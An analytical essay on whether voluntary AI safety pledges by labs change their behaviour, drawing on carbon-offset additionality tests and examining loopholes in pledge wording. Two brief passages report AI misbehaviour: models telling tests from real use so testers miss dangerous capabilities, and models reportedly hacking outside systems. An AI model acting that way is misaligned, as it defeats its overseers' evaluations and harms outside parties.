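# Judging whether voluntary AI safety commitments change what AI labs do

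## What the labs have promised and what it means for a promise to change something

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about safety when no law requires them to. Most come from labs, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). Since 2023, labs have signed pledges with governments and published their own safety policies. People still dispute how much of the labs' safety work exists because of these promises.

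Seven companies accepted the list of promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth is to publish a report with every significant new model, covering the safety tests the company ran, the model's main limitations and its effects on problems such as bias. A lab that already published such reports could keep this promise without changing anything it did. Another lab, which had never published one, might start because it had signed. Anyone who checked a year later whether the reports existed would find no difference between the two labs.

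### The commitments from 2023 to 2026

The White House list has eight items. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack a model to find out what harm it can do) and to share what they learn about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining items are the capability reports, research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and work on problems like cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

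Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the first seven signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September 2023 the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signer on 26 July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Not all sixteen are labs. For instance, Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Salesforce sells business software.

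In May 2024 the UK and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the signers, along with Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signers made a new promise to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, before the next summit in France. They also promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The remaining commitments repeated all eight White House items in nearly the same words,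 so companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft had now made those promises twice.

Some labs had safety frameworks before anyone at the Seoul summit asked for them, including Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during the Paris summit of February 2025, lists newer frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

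Three more documents appeared in late 2026. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on controls and auditing that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In the Paris Call of 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are ten statements of values, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries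 House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions contributors from the labs but no signatories.

### Compliance, additionality and adequacy

When someone asks whether a commitment "worked", they may have any of three questions in mind.

A lab complies with a commitment if it does what it promised, whatever the reason. Outsiders can often check compliance from public records, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does for the companies that signed the White House commitments.

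Additionality is the part of a lab's safety behaviour that exists only because of the commitment. The term comes from carbon-offset markets, where someone who pays a landowner to leave a forest standing wants to know whether the landowner would otherwise have cut it down. Judging additionality requires a baseline, which is the best estimate of what the lab would have done without the commitment. The lab's conduct on the day before it signed is usually the wrong baseline, because its practices might have changed anyway. Labs were growing quickly in 2023, their models were becoming more capable and governments were drafting rules, so a lab might well have adopted a new practice in 2024 without a pledge.

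Adequacy means the behaviour is enough to be safe, whatever caused it. A lab could start red-teaming because of a pledge, do all the red-teaming it promised, and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which means testers can miss a dangerous capability. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies that made the 2023 promises never explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model.

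A company may answer its critics with a list of published reports, which concerns compliance, and the critics may reply with a list of remaining dangers, which concerns adequacy. Both lists can be accurate, and the two sides can argue for a long time without discussing additionality, meaning whether the commitment changed what the company did.

Compliance is an especially poor guide to it, because the two come apart in both directions. The cases in this table are invented.

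| | The lab would have done it anyway | The lab would not have done it |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise kept** | A lab promises capability reports and publishes them, as it always has. No effect. | A lab with no reward scheme for reported flaws promises one and sets it up. Large effect. |
| **Promise partly broken** | A lab promises outside tests of every model and tests seven in ten, the same share as before and the share it had planned. No effect. | A lab that had no plans for outside tests promises them for every model and manages seven in ten. Large effect. |

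The bottom row matters most in practice, since journalists tend to report a half-kept promise as a failure. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. One in four is a dismal compliance rate, but it would be the same whether or not the agreement had changed anything. If none of the four would otherwise have let a government body test an unreleased model, the agreement changed what one lab did. If that lab had been planning to do so anyway, the agreement had achieved nothing by then.

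### The effect as a difference between two probabilities

A simple formula makes the idea more exact:

**Effect = P(practice with the commitment) − P(practice without the commitment)**

A "practice" here is one specific thing that a lab either does or does not do in a given period, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. The second probability is the baseline expressed as a number. Treating a practice as all-or-nothing simplifies things, since labs do most things to some degree, but it is good enough to show where intuition goes wrong.

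The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Practice | With the commitment | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing of models | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Strong protection of model weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Suppose a hundred labs sign both promises. Ninety-five test externally, but ninety would have done so anyway, so that promise changed what five labs do. Fifty protect their weights strongly, and only twenty would have done so without the promise, so it changed what thirty labs do. The promise to protect weights had six times the effect, even though fewer labs kept it.

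We have reason to expect gaps of this sort in real life, whatever the true numbers are. In the 2023 White House text, the companies acknowledged that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products". A lab that needs testing to sell its models will mostly test them even without a pledge. Labs also have a commercial motive to protect their weights, which are their most valuable property. But protection strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and part of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab, so a lab might put off that protection unless something pushed it to act.

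The formula also limits how large the effect can be. With a baseline of 0.90, a pledge can add at most 0.10, even if every signer keeps it. The effect also cannot exceed the rate at which labs follow the promised practice, so a promise that every signer broke did nothing for that practice. The compliance rate is therefore an upper bound on the effect, but it gives very little information about how far below that bound the effect lies.

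A pledge can even have a negative effect. If it persuades legislators to drop a law that would have required the same practice of everyone, labs may do less than they would have done without the pledge. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would help bring about regulation or block it.

Wildeford argues that a promise with no penalty attached can still raise the first probability through reputation, because a company that has signed knows that the government and the public are watching and that backsliding can bring outrage or a law. This depends on somebody actually watching. Wildeford also gives the main reason for doubt: competition puts labs in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off being careful but each gains by cutting corners. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise does nothing, because each lab does better by breaking it whatever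 the others do. A joint promise can help more if each lab would rather be careful as long as its rivals are too, and only needs some assurance that they will be. It is not obvious which of these situations describes the AI industry, and the answer may differ from one practice to another.

### Why nobody can observe the baseline

Researchers can estimate the first probability by counting model releases, reading what the labs published with them and checking how often signers did what they had promised. They have no such record for the second. Anthropic signed in July 2023, so nobody can observe what it would have done through 2026 if it had declined. Statisticians call this missing history a counterfactual, and more data about what the signers did will not supply it.

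Comparing signers with companies that never signed is an imperfect test, because companies choose whether to sign, and the willing ones may have been going to behave that way regardless. Apple may be an example. Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's signature was "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had presented the month before. If so, the signature followed from Apple's existing business plans.

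Comparing a lab with its own past has a different weakness, because a lab may promise something it already planned to do. Five days after the White House announcement of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. The signers had just promised to establish or join such a forum, and Ee and O'Brien thought the launch lent weight to the commitments. But the four companies may have been planning the forum before they made the promise. Five days is very little time to found an industry body, so some earlier planning seems likely, though the White House talks may have sped up the launch. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise but were not among the founders.

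Any figure for the baseline is therefore an estimate, and small errors in it can greatly change the estimated effect. In the external testing example, the compliance rate is 0.95, so a true baseline between 0.80 and 0.94 would mean an effect between 0.15 and 0.01. With the same compliance rate, the promise might be responsible for a meaningful share of the testing or for almost none of it.

### Who needs the answer

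Legislators most directly need to know whether pledges change behavior, because they have to choose between relying on pledges and passing laws. The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the US government was still relying on self-regulation three years later. A legislator should look at both probabilities, not only the difference between them, because a pledge can have a small effect either when nearly every lab already behaved well or when nearly every lab ignored it. The case for a law is much stronger if they ignored it. In the illustrative figures, a perfectly obeyed law on external testing would add at most 0.05 to the probability already reached under the pledge, while one on model weights could add 0.50.

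A customer, such as a hospital that buys access to a model, cares first whether the safeguard exists. Why it exists becomes important when circumstances change. Wildeford recounts that Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but had withdrawn the promise by February 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. A lab can likewise drop a safeguard that rests only on a promise, but it has another reason to keep one that its business needs.

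Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee with such a warning would want to know whether a published commitment makes management any more likely to act on it.

Investors have a financial stake in whether a lab's commitments constrain it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the company's commitments constrain it, they may delay products and reduce revenue. If they do not, shareholders bear more of the risk described in the prospectus than the commitments suggest. A pledge that makes a safeguard common practice may also make it easier to sue a lab that skips the safeguard, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent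 often look at what similar companies do.

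## How carbon-offset markets test additionality and where the tests fail

Since the early 2000s, officials and auditors in carbon-offset markets have had to decide whether thousands of projects were additional, with money at stake in each decision. They wrote formal tests for this, and researchers later checked many of the decisions, a large share of which look wrong. The tests are still useful because each one points to a kind of evidence that can also help in judging an AI lab's pledge. Labs could also get around such tests in the same ways that offset applicants did.

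### What an offset is

Suppose the law allows a European power company to emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the company is on course to emit 101,000. It can cut 1,000 tonnes at its own plants, or it can buy 1,000 carbon credits from a project elsewhere, such as an Indian wind farm that replaces electricity from coal. Each credit stands for one tonne that the project kept out of the air. If the wind farm exists because of the credit money, its savings cancel out the company's extra 1,000 tonnes. But if the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits offset nothing, however well it runs, and the sale lets the company add 1,000 tonnes to total emissions.

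The largest offset programme is the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) projects that it will have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, equivalent to roughly the combined emissions of the United States and Europe in 2019. To get credits, a developer writes a design document arguing that the project is additional. The host country's government must approve the project, an accredited private verifier checks it, and a UN board makes the final decision.

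### Tests of law and profit

The tests usually follow the order in the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) from the UN's climate body, UNFCCC. A project that is the first of its kind in its area passes immediately. Otherwise, the developer lists the alternatives that current law allows, shows that the project would be unprofitable or faces another barrier, and then shows that similar projects are not already common.

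The list of lawful alternatives is a check for regulatory surplus, the part of a project that goes beyond what the law already requires. The evidence is the host country's laws and how well officials enforce them. If a country requires landfills to burn off their methane, a landfill should earn no credits for doing so.

Governments did more of the gaming here than developers. A climate law can make some of a country's own projects ineligible for credits, and the lost revenue gives the country a reason not to pass it. The UN board tried to remove that reason by telling developers to exclude from their baselines any policy adopted after 2001 that favoured cleaner technology. Developers could then claim credit for reductions that a law or subsidy had already secured. In a report for the European Commission, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016)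 concluded that no rule can avoid both problems. They also cited work by Lui suggesting that China may have lowered its guaranteed prices for wind power so that wind farms would keep looking unprofitable.

More than three-quarters of all projects relied on investment analysis. The developer usually estimates the project's rate of return without credits and compares it with a benchmark, the minimum return an investor would accept. A return below the benchmark counts as proof that nobody would have built the project without the credits.

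A developer who chooses the estimates has a good chance of getting the result it needs. Nearly all Chinese wind farms used a government benchmark return of 8%. Most reported a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. With credits, a great many were just above 8% and very few were just below it. Developers might have produced this pattern innocently by dropping projects that would miss the benchmark even with credits. Cames and colleagues therefore recalculated the returns with a credit price of €10, the median that developers had assumed across the whole programme. Many of the wind farms now fell short, including about 70 whose developers had assumed prices as high as €17. More than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects they examined would also have missed their benchmark at €10. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove cheating, and forecasts of the credit price did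 vary widely. But some developers also reported using one set of figures for the UN and another for their lenders.

In 2007 fewer than half of the sampled applications gave detailed figures for costs and revenues, and by 2014 more than 80% did. This let outsiders repeat the arithmetic, but they still could not tell whether the developer believed the inputs. Profit also does not always decide whether a project gets built. Governments often build dams and power stations for energy security or political reasons, and in those cases a low return on paper is weak evidence that the project needed credits.

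### Tests of obstacles, custom and timing

Some profitable projects never happen, perhaps because banks refuse to lend or the technology is new and risky. Barrier analysis lets a developer use such an obstacle to argue that a project is additional. The developer has to show that the obstacle would stop the project, that at least one alternative could go ahead despite it, and that credits would overcome it.

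Every project faces barriers of some kind. Early applicants offered anecdotes as evidence of theirs, and some people in the market claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered this way. Few applicants explained how the credits would help them overcome the barriers. For example, a developer that says sandstorms might damage a wind farm should show why a particular sum of credit money makes that risk acceptable. In late 2009 the UN board told developers to put a price on any barrier that money could remove and include it in the investment analysis. The share of projects that relied on barriers alone then fell from about 24% to 1% or 2%.

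In the common practice test, a developer counts how many similar plants in the area already use the project's technology. If more than three do, and they make up more than 20% of the total, the project counts as business as usual and fails. Cames and colleagues consider this test more objective than investment or barrier analysis because it relies on facts about a whole sector rather than guesses about a developer's motives.

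Developers got around the common-practice test by choosing which plants to compare their project with. In a sample of 30 projects, 24 limited the comparison to an area smaller than the whole country. A developer could also call another plant "different" because of its fuel, its size or the investment climate when its owner decided to build. The rules also left other CDM projects out of the count, so if every new wind farm in a country registered for credits, wind power could never become common practice there, even with more than half the market. In nine of the 30 cases, the verifier just repeated the developer's claims.

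Credits cannot have caused a project if the developer heard about them only after starting to build. The CDM therefore requires evidence of prior consideration, such as board minutes or a contract with a carbon consultant showing that the developer weighed the credits before deciding to go ahead. In the early years, only 36% of the projects that retroactively applied for credits supplied any such evidence, and some developers reportedly backdated their documents. Since August 2008, developers have had to notify the UN and the host government within 180 days of a project's start, which makes backdating much harder.

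Cames and colleagues judge that this rule now largely works as intended, although they would cut the 180 days to 30. The rule can exclude projects whose developers sent no notice, but it cannot show that the remaining projects are additional, because a developer who was going to build anyway can also send one.

### Benchmarks for a whole sector

Officials can also set one standardised baseline for an entire sector. In the CDM version, they choose a reference technology from those that produce most of the sector's output. Cleaner technologies can then be listed as passing automatically, provided they are also less profitable or face barriers. Developers using a listed technology don't have to prove anything about their own plans.

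Most of these baselines were optional, so developers could pick whichever figure earned them more credits. In Burundi, the official baseline for efficient cookstoves assumed that each city dweller burned 1.5 tonnes of non-renewable wood a year. An existing project had used 1.21 tonnes, based on a more recent survey. If the official figure had come first, that project could have adopted it and earned more credits for the same stoves.

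A baseline can fail as a test of additionality even when everyone is honest. In California's forest programme, which covers land across the United States, the baseline is often the average amount of carbon per hectare in similar forest in the region. Owners whose forests already held more than the average could sign up, change nothing and collect credits for the difference, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 90 such projects, which found that owners had been logging this land less than the average for decades before they joined. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the programme had changed anything overall. Similarly, an AI lab that is already more careful than its rivals could sign a safety pledge pegged to the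 industry average and meet it without changing anything.

### What researchers found when they checked

Besides reviewing the rules, Cames and colleagues rated twelve types of project. They gave 85% of the projects a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were both additional and not overstated, and 2% a high likelihood. By volume of potential credits for 2013 to 2020, the shares were 73% and 7%. The ratings are expert judgements about whole project types rather than measurements of individual projects, so the totals don't show any exceptions within a type. For example, all 2,362 wind farms got the same low rating, mainly because credit revenue was small compared with the cost of building a wind farm.

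Calel and colleagues gathered data on 1,346 Indian wind farms from 1992 to 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. To avoid estimating profits, they looked for pairs in which the better project received credits and the worse one was built without them. In 2011, for example, developers built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat with CDM support. That same year, a 7.5-megawatt farm went up ten miles away without it, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the worse project was worth building without credits, the better one must have been too.

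Let V be what a wind farm is worth to its developer without credits, and R the lowest value at which a developer would build. For a supported wind farm *s* and an unsupported one *u*, the argument is:

**V(s) ≥ V(u) ≥ R**

Somebody built *u* without credits, so V(u) ≥ R. V(s) should be at least V(u) if *s* dates from the same state and year as *u* and is at least as large, as windy and as close to a grid connection.

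This method identified 257 of the 476 supported wind farms as non-additional, and those 257 held 52% of the credits. It misses any non-additional project that has no worse neighbour for comparison, so the true non-additional share is probably higher. A lottery among all the wind farms would very likely have given fewer credits to non-additional projects.

The argument assumes that the paired farms didn't differ in any other important way. When the researchers compared only farms in the same village and year, the share they identified as non-additional fell from 54% to 13%, although many villages had no pair to compare. Even then, choosing farms by lottery would have done better than the programme more often than not. The programme could also have broken even on emissions if the remaining supported farms had encouraged enough other wind farms. But each of their credits would have needed to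 save 2.12 tonnes, which would make them responsible for half of all the unsupported wind power in India.

Forests are harder to rank by profitability, so they need another method. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023) used synthetic controls. Researchers build a synthetic control as a weighted mix of areas outside the project, chosen so that past deforestation in the mix closely matches that in the project area. Later deforestation in the mix serves as the baseline. Probst and colleagues combined these results with an earlier study by West's team and found that 32 projects had achieved 8.2% of the reductions behind their credits. Guizar-Coutiño's team built its control group differently and got 42% for a partly overlapping set of projects.

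For the 26 projects that both teams studied, the averages were closer, at 10.5% and 18.5%, but the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.4. Both teams found that the projects had delivered far less than they sold, but they often disagreed about which projects had done well.

Probst and colleagues also pulled together 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued to date. They scored each project with this formula:

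**Achieved share = (A × I) / C**

A project's score is A × I / C, where A is its additionality from 0 to 1, I is the number of tonnes by which its emissions fell below the baseline, and C is the number of credits it received. A project that received 100 credits and cut 40 tonnes scores 40% if the cut was fully additional, 20% if A is 0.5, and zero if the project would have gone ahead without the credits.

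| Project type | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Forest management in the US | No significant reduction |

The overall figure was below 16%. The score also falls when a project exaggerates a real reduction, so this does not mean that 84% of offsets were not additional. The cookstove figure comes almost entirely from a study that recalculated fuel savings and left additionality out. The results also exclude some kinds of project, such as landfill methane, which Cames and colleagues had rated as likely to be additional but for which Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies.

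### HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It traps so much heat that the UN's rules for 2013 to 2020 count one tonne of it as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying it is cheap, and at a credit price of €10, a plant would earn €148,000 for every tonne it destroyed. By the end of 2013, 19 plants had collected 516 million credits, 36% of all the credits the CDM had issued.

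These projects rightly passed the additionality test. Before the CDM, no such plant in a developing country had equipment to destroy the gas, and the owners had no commercial reason to install any. But the credits were worth more than the refrigerant. Calel and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to make more HFC-23 so that they could destroy it. Probst and colleagues report that two CDM plants made less of the gas when they could not claim credits for it. In Russia, under a sister scheme, plants abruptly increased their waste gas when producing more began to earn them more credits. Their output of SF6 exceeded standard values by up to 85 times.

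The destruction was additional, but plants produced some of the gas only because they were rewarded for destroying it. The UN board later fixed the amount of gas a plant could claim credits for at 1% of its refrigerant output, however much gas it produced. By January 2016 the board had issued no credits under the new rule, because demand for credits had collapsed.

Labs could face a weaker version of this temptation. A lab that expects praise for each new promise might hold back a finished safeguard until it can announce it at a summit. The safeguard would then look like a result of the summit, even though the lab would have introduced it sooner without one.

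### Why the tests failed

Developers knew far more about their projects than the people judging them, and they gained from a favourable verdict. A verifier could tell whether a forecast of electricity prices was within the normal range, but not whether the developer had picked it to get that verdict. The CDM also didn't require developers to confirm that their information was true, although some other schemes do.

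Developers also set much of the baseline themselves. In the forest projects, they chose the reference areas whose past deforestation was used to predict what would happen without the project, and West's team attributes much of the overstatement to this choice. Baselines also became outdated, because many projects could renew their credits every seven years for up to 21 years, and the board did not check at renewal whether the project would by then have happened anyway. AI safety pledges can become outdated in the same way, since a practice that labs would have adopted only under a pledge in 2023 may be normal by 2026.

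Verifiers had little reason to object, because developers choose and pay them, and a verifier known for rejecting projects would lose business. Calel and colleagues report that verifiers passed practically every application that a host government had approved, and that the UN board then accepted more than 95% of those. The wind-farm results make it hard to believe that pass rates were high because weak projects never applied. India's government did not check either. According to a leaked 2008 diplomatic cable, a senior official of its CDM authority, who also chaired the UN board, admitted that the authority took the developer "at his word".

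Even better judges would have struggled to tell whether some projects were additional. For a typical wind farm in China or India, credits added two or three percentage points to a return that also depended on the wind, the electricity price and the cost of construction. Cames and colleagues describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Judges could be much more confident about projects that earn money only from credits, such as destroying a waste gas, because hardly anyone would do that without being paid.

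It may therefore be better to sort projects by type before reviewing their paperwork. Verra and the Gold Standard, two private bodies that certify offsets, have since stopped accepting wind farms in most countries. However, VoxDev, an economics website, warns that the offset rules of the Paris Agreement and of new markets in China and India are similar to the CDM's and risk repeating its problems.

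### The case for looser tests

IETA (2017), the trade association for carbon markets, disputed this picture, writing to Cames and Harthan that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had improved steadily. Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique* called their study helpful but overzealous. Cames and Harthan's team itself credits the CDM with bringing new technology and money to developing countries.

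Strict tests also cost money and exclude good projects. Some stakeholders warned that if the UN board checked standardised baselines too strictly, the poorest countries might never get one approved. The board has exempted countries with few projects from part of the checks.

Suppose 100 projects apply and only 20 of them need the credits to go ahead (these numbers are invented). A lenient test passes all 20, along with 60 of the other 80. A strict test passes 10 of the 20 and 8 of the others. Of the projects that pass, 56% need the credits under the strict test, compared with 25% under the lenient one, but the strict test also rejects half of the projects that need them.

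For offsets, a strict test still looks better than a lenient one. A good credit leaves total emissions unchanged, because the buyer emits what the project saves, so rejecting one mainly makes a climate target more expensive to meet. Accepting a bad credit adds a tonne to total emissions. Mistakes about AI labs' pledges have different consequences. Someone who wrongly dismisses a pledge may abandon one that was working, and someone who wrongly trusts a pledge may leave a danger unaddressed. A legislator deciding whether a law is necessary might reasonably demand stricter proof than an employee deciding whether to bring up the pledge in an argument with management.

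### The tests as questions about a pledge

Each of the six tests has a counterpart for AI labs.

| Offset test | Question about a lab's pledge | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory surplus | Did any law that applied to the lab already require this? | A law in one country may shape what the lab does everywhere. |
| Investment analysis | Would the practice have paid for itself, for example through better products or safer trade secrets? | A lab can present a profitable measure as a sacrifice. |
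| Barrier analysis | What had stopped the lab from doing this before, and how did the pledge remove the obstacle? | Every lab can name an obstacle. |
| Common practice | How many comparable labs already did this, whether or not they signed? | The result changes with the choice of "comparable" labs. |
| Prior consideration | Do records from before the decision show that the lab weighed the pledge? | A lab can discuss a pledge and then do what it had planned anyway. |
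| Standardised benchmark | Does the promise go beyond a standard of normal practice that somebody other than the lab set? | Labs already above the standard can sign without changing. |

If the law already required an action, or the action began before the credit or pledge, that is strong evidence that it isn't additional. Passing any of these tests only makes additionality more likely. An early start doesn't always rule it out, though. Cames and colleagues point out that some existing projects, such as landfills that burn off their methane, might stop if the credits stopped. A pledge can likewise sustain a practice that began before it. If a lab was already testing its models when it signed, the pledge did not start the testing, but it might be the reason the testing survived later cuts.

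### Where the comparison breaks down

Calel and colleagues could compare 476 supported wind farms with 870 unsupported ones, whereas only sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, so one unusual company can swing an average. The two forest studies also show that a verdict on a single project can be unreliable even with good data. But someone judging a handful of labs can study each one much more closely than the UN board could study a wind farm, using sources such as internal messages and former employees' accounts.

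A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, so researchers can add up results from forests and factories. No common unit covers both a red-teaming report and better protection for model weights. Anyone judging a pledge therefore has to assess each practice separately, and a statement like "the commitments were 30% additional" would mean very little.

Investment analysis translates less well to pledges than the other tests do, because a pledge, unlike a credit, has no price. A wind developer can work out roughly what credits will add to its return. A lab that signs a pledge gets goodwill, and perhaps some influence over future rules, but would struggle to put a figure on either. We can therefore ask whether a practice was profitable without the pledge, but we cannot calculate whether the pledge was enough to change the lab's decision.

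A worthless carbon credit does harm as soon as a polluter uses it to justify emitting another tonne. Because AI safety pledges aren't sold by the unit, an empty one does that kind of harm only if somebody relies on it, such as a government that drops a planned law.

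## Reading the text for anything a lab could fail to do

Anyone judging a safety pledge first has to work out from its wording what the lab has promised, by asking what the lab would have to do to break it. People judging a carbon offset project already know what the developer has promised, because each credit stands for one tonne. If nothing would break the pledge, it cannot oblige the lab to change anything, and there is little point in estimating a baseline. An employee might still quote a vague promise in an argument with management, but a manager can always reply that the company is already keeping it.

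Passing this test proves very little, because a lab can promise in exact terms to go on doing what it already does.

### A checklist for the wording

The clauses below come from the White House commitments of July 2023, the revised version from that September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), the Seoul commitments, and labs' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the framework clauses. Some labs have since replaced the framework versions it examined, including Anthropic in February 2026.

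| What to check | Hard to break | Possible to break |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Work toward information sharing" (White House, July) | "Commit to publish reports" on significant new models (White House, July) |
| Scope | Models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" (White House, July) | Models more powerful than the company's own best (White House, September) |
| Trigger | A model that "would uniquely enable" a threat (Meta) | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months (OpenAI) |
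| Deadline | Develop watermarks for AI-generated images, with no date (White House, July) | Publish a safety framework by the next summit (Seoul) |
| Evidence | A "robust" programme to detect insider threats (White House, July) | Outside audits of compliance every year (G42) |
| Who decides | An "appropriate governance function" (Google DeepMind) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) |
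| Change or exit | Companies "intend" to keep the promises until regulations replace them (White House, July) | Publish the reasons for any change of approach (Seoul) |

A promise can start with a firm verb and then switch to a weaker one. In the July text, companies "commit to publish reports" on their new models, but those reports "should include" safety tests and the results of red-teaming. A lab that published a report with no test results would still have done what it committed to do. It also only had to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities where disclosure was "responsible", which is for the lab to judge. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

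Meta's trigger depends on what other companies do. If a rival's model could already enable the same attack, Meta's model would not "uniquely" enable it and so would not reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. Other labs set thresholds at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining "meaningful". The UK government and the signers agreed in the Seoul text that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

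A lab could break some promises without outsiders being able to tell. The White House signers promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it. A security engineer inside the lab could notice a breach by checking a list of accounts, so the clause can still change what the lab does, but outsiders such as journalists would need an audit or a leak to judge it. The Seoul signers promised more openness in general, except about commercial secrets whose disclosure would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself which secrets qualify.

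The companies also make most of the decisions. Under the Seoul commitments, a lab sets out a process for continuing with a risky model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where "they" are the companies. A lab that honestly but wrongly judged its model safe would not have broken this clause. OpenAI's framework let its leadership accept residual risks, and even decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group, although the board of directors could reverse the decision. Naming the people who decide gives others something to check, even though it doesn't ensure good decisions. A lab could easily have failed a clause on either of two such details that Ee and O'Brien noted were missing from the 2023 promise on red-teaming: whether senior staff had to see the results before approving a release, and whether outside experts would test the final model or only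 an earlier version.

### The two scope clauses of 2023

The White House text of July 2023 limited its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to exceed. The September text, which eight more companies signed, instead compared new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

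To see the difference, suppose everyone agrees on a score for a model's overall power. Suppose also that the leading lab's best model scores 80 and a smaller lab's best scores 60.

| New model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab, score 85 | Covered | Covered |
| Smaller lab, score 70 | Not covered | Covered |
| Smaller lab, score 58, but unusually good at biology | Not covered | Not covered |

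Under the July wording, the smaller lab could release its new model without any red-teaming and still keep its promise. The September wording closes that gap, which mattered because many of the new signers were not at the frontier. But neither version covers the third model, a weaker one with a dangerous speciality, which is the kind of model that red-teaming for biological risks should catch. There is also no agreed score for overall power, so a lab whose new model is better at coding and worse at mathematics can argue about whether it is "overall more powerful".

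The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean the frontier of July 2023, in which case the promises would soon have covered every leading lab's new flagship, because all of them overtook GPT-4. It could also mean the frontier on the day of each release, in which case the promises would never cover a model from a lab that always came second. The list of named models suggests a fixed date, but the companies intended the promises to last until regulation arrived, and nothing in the text rules out a moving frontier. The September version has the same problem with a company's "current" best model.

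The September text had a wider scope, but its duties were softer. Companies now had to pay attention to dangers such as biological weapons only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Information sharing had to be consistent with "contractual obligations", which companies could shape because they write their own contracts.

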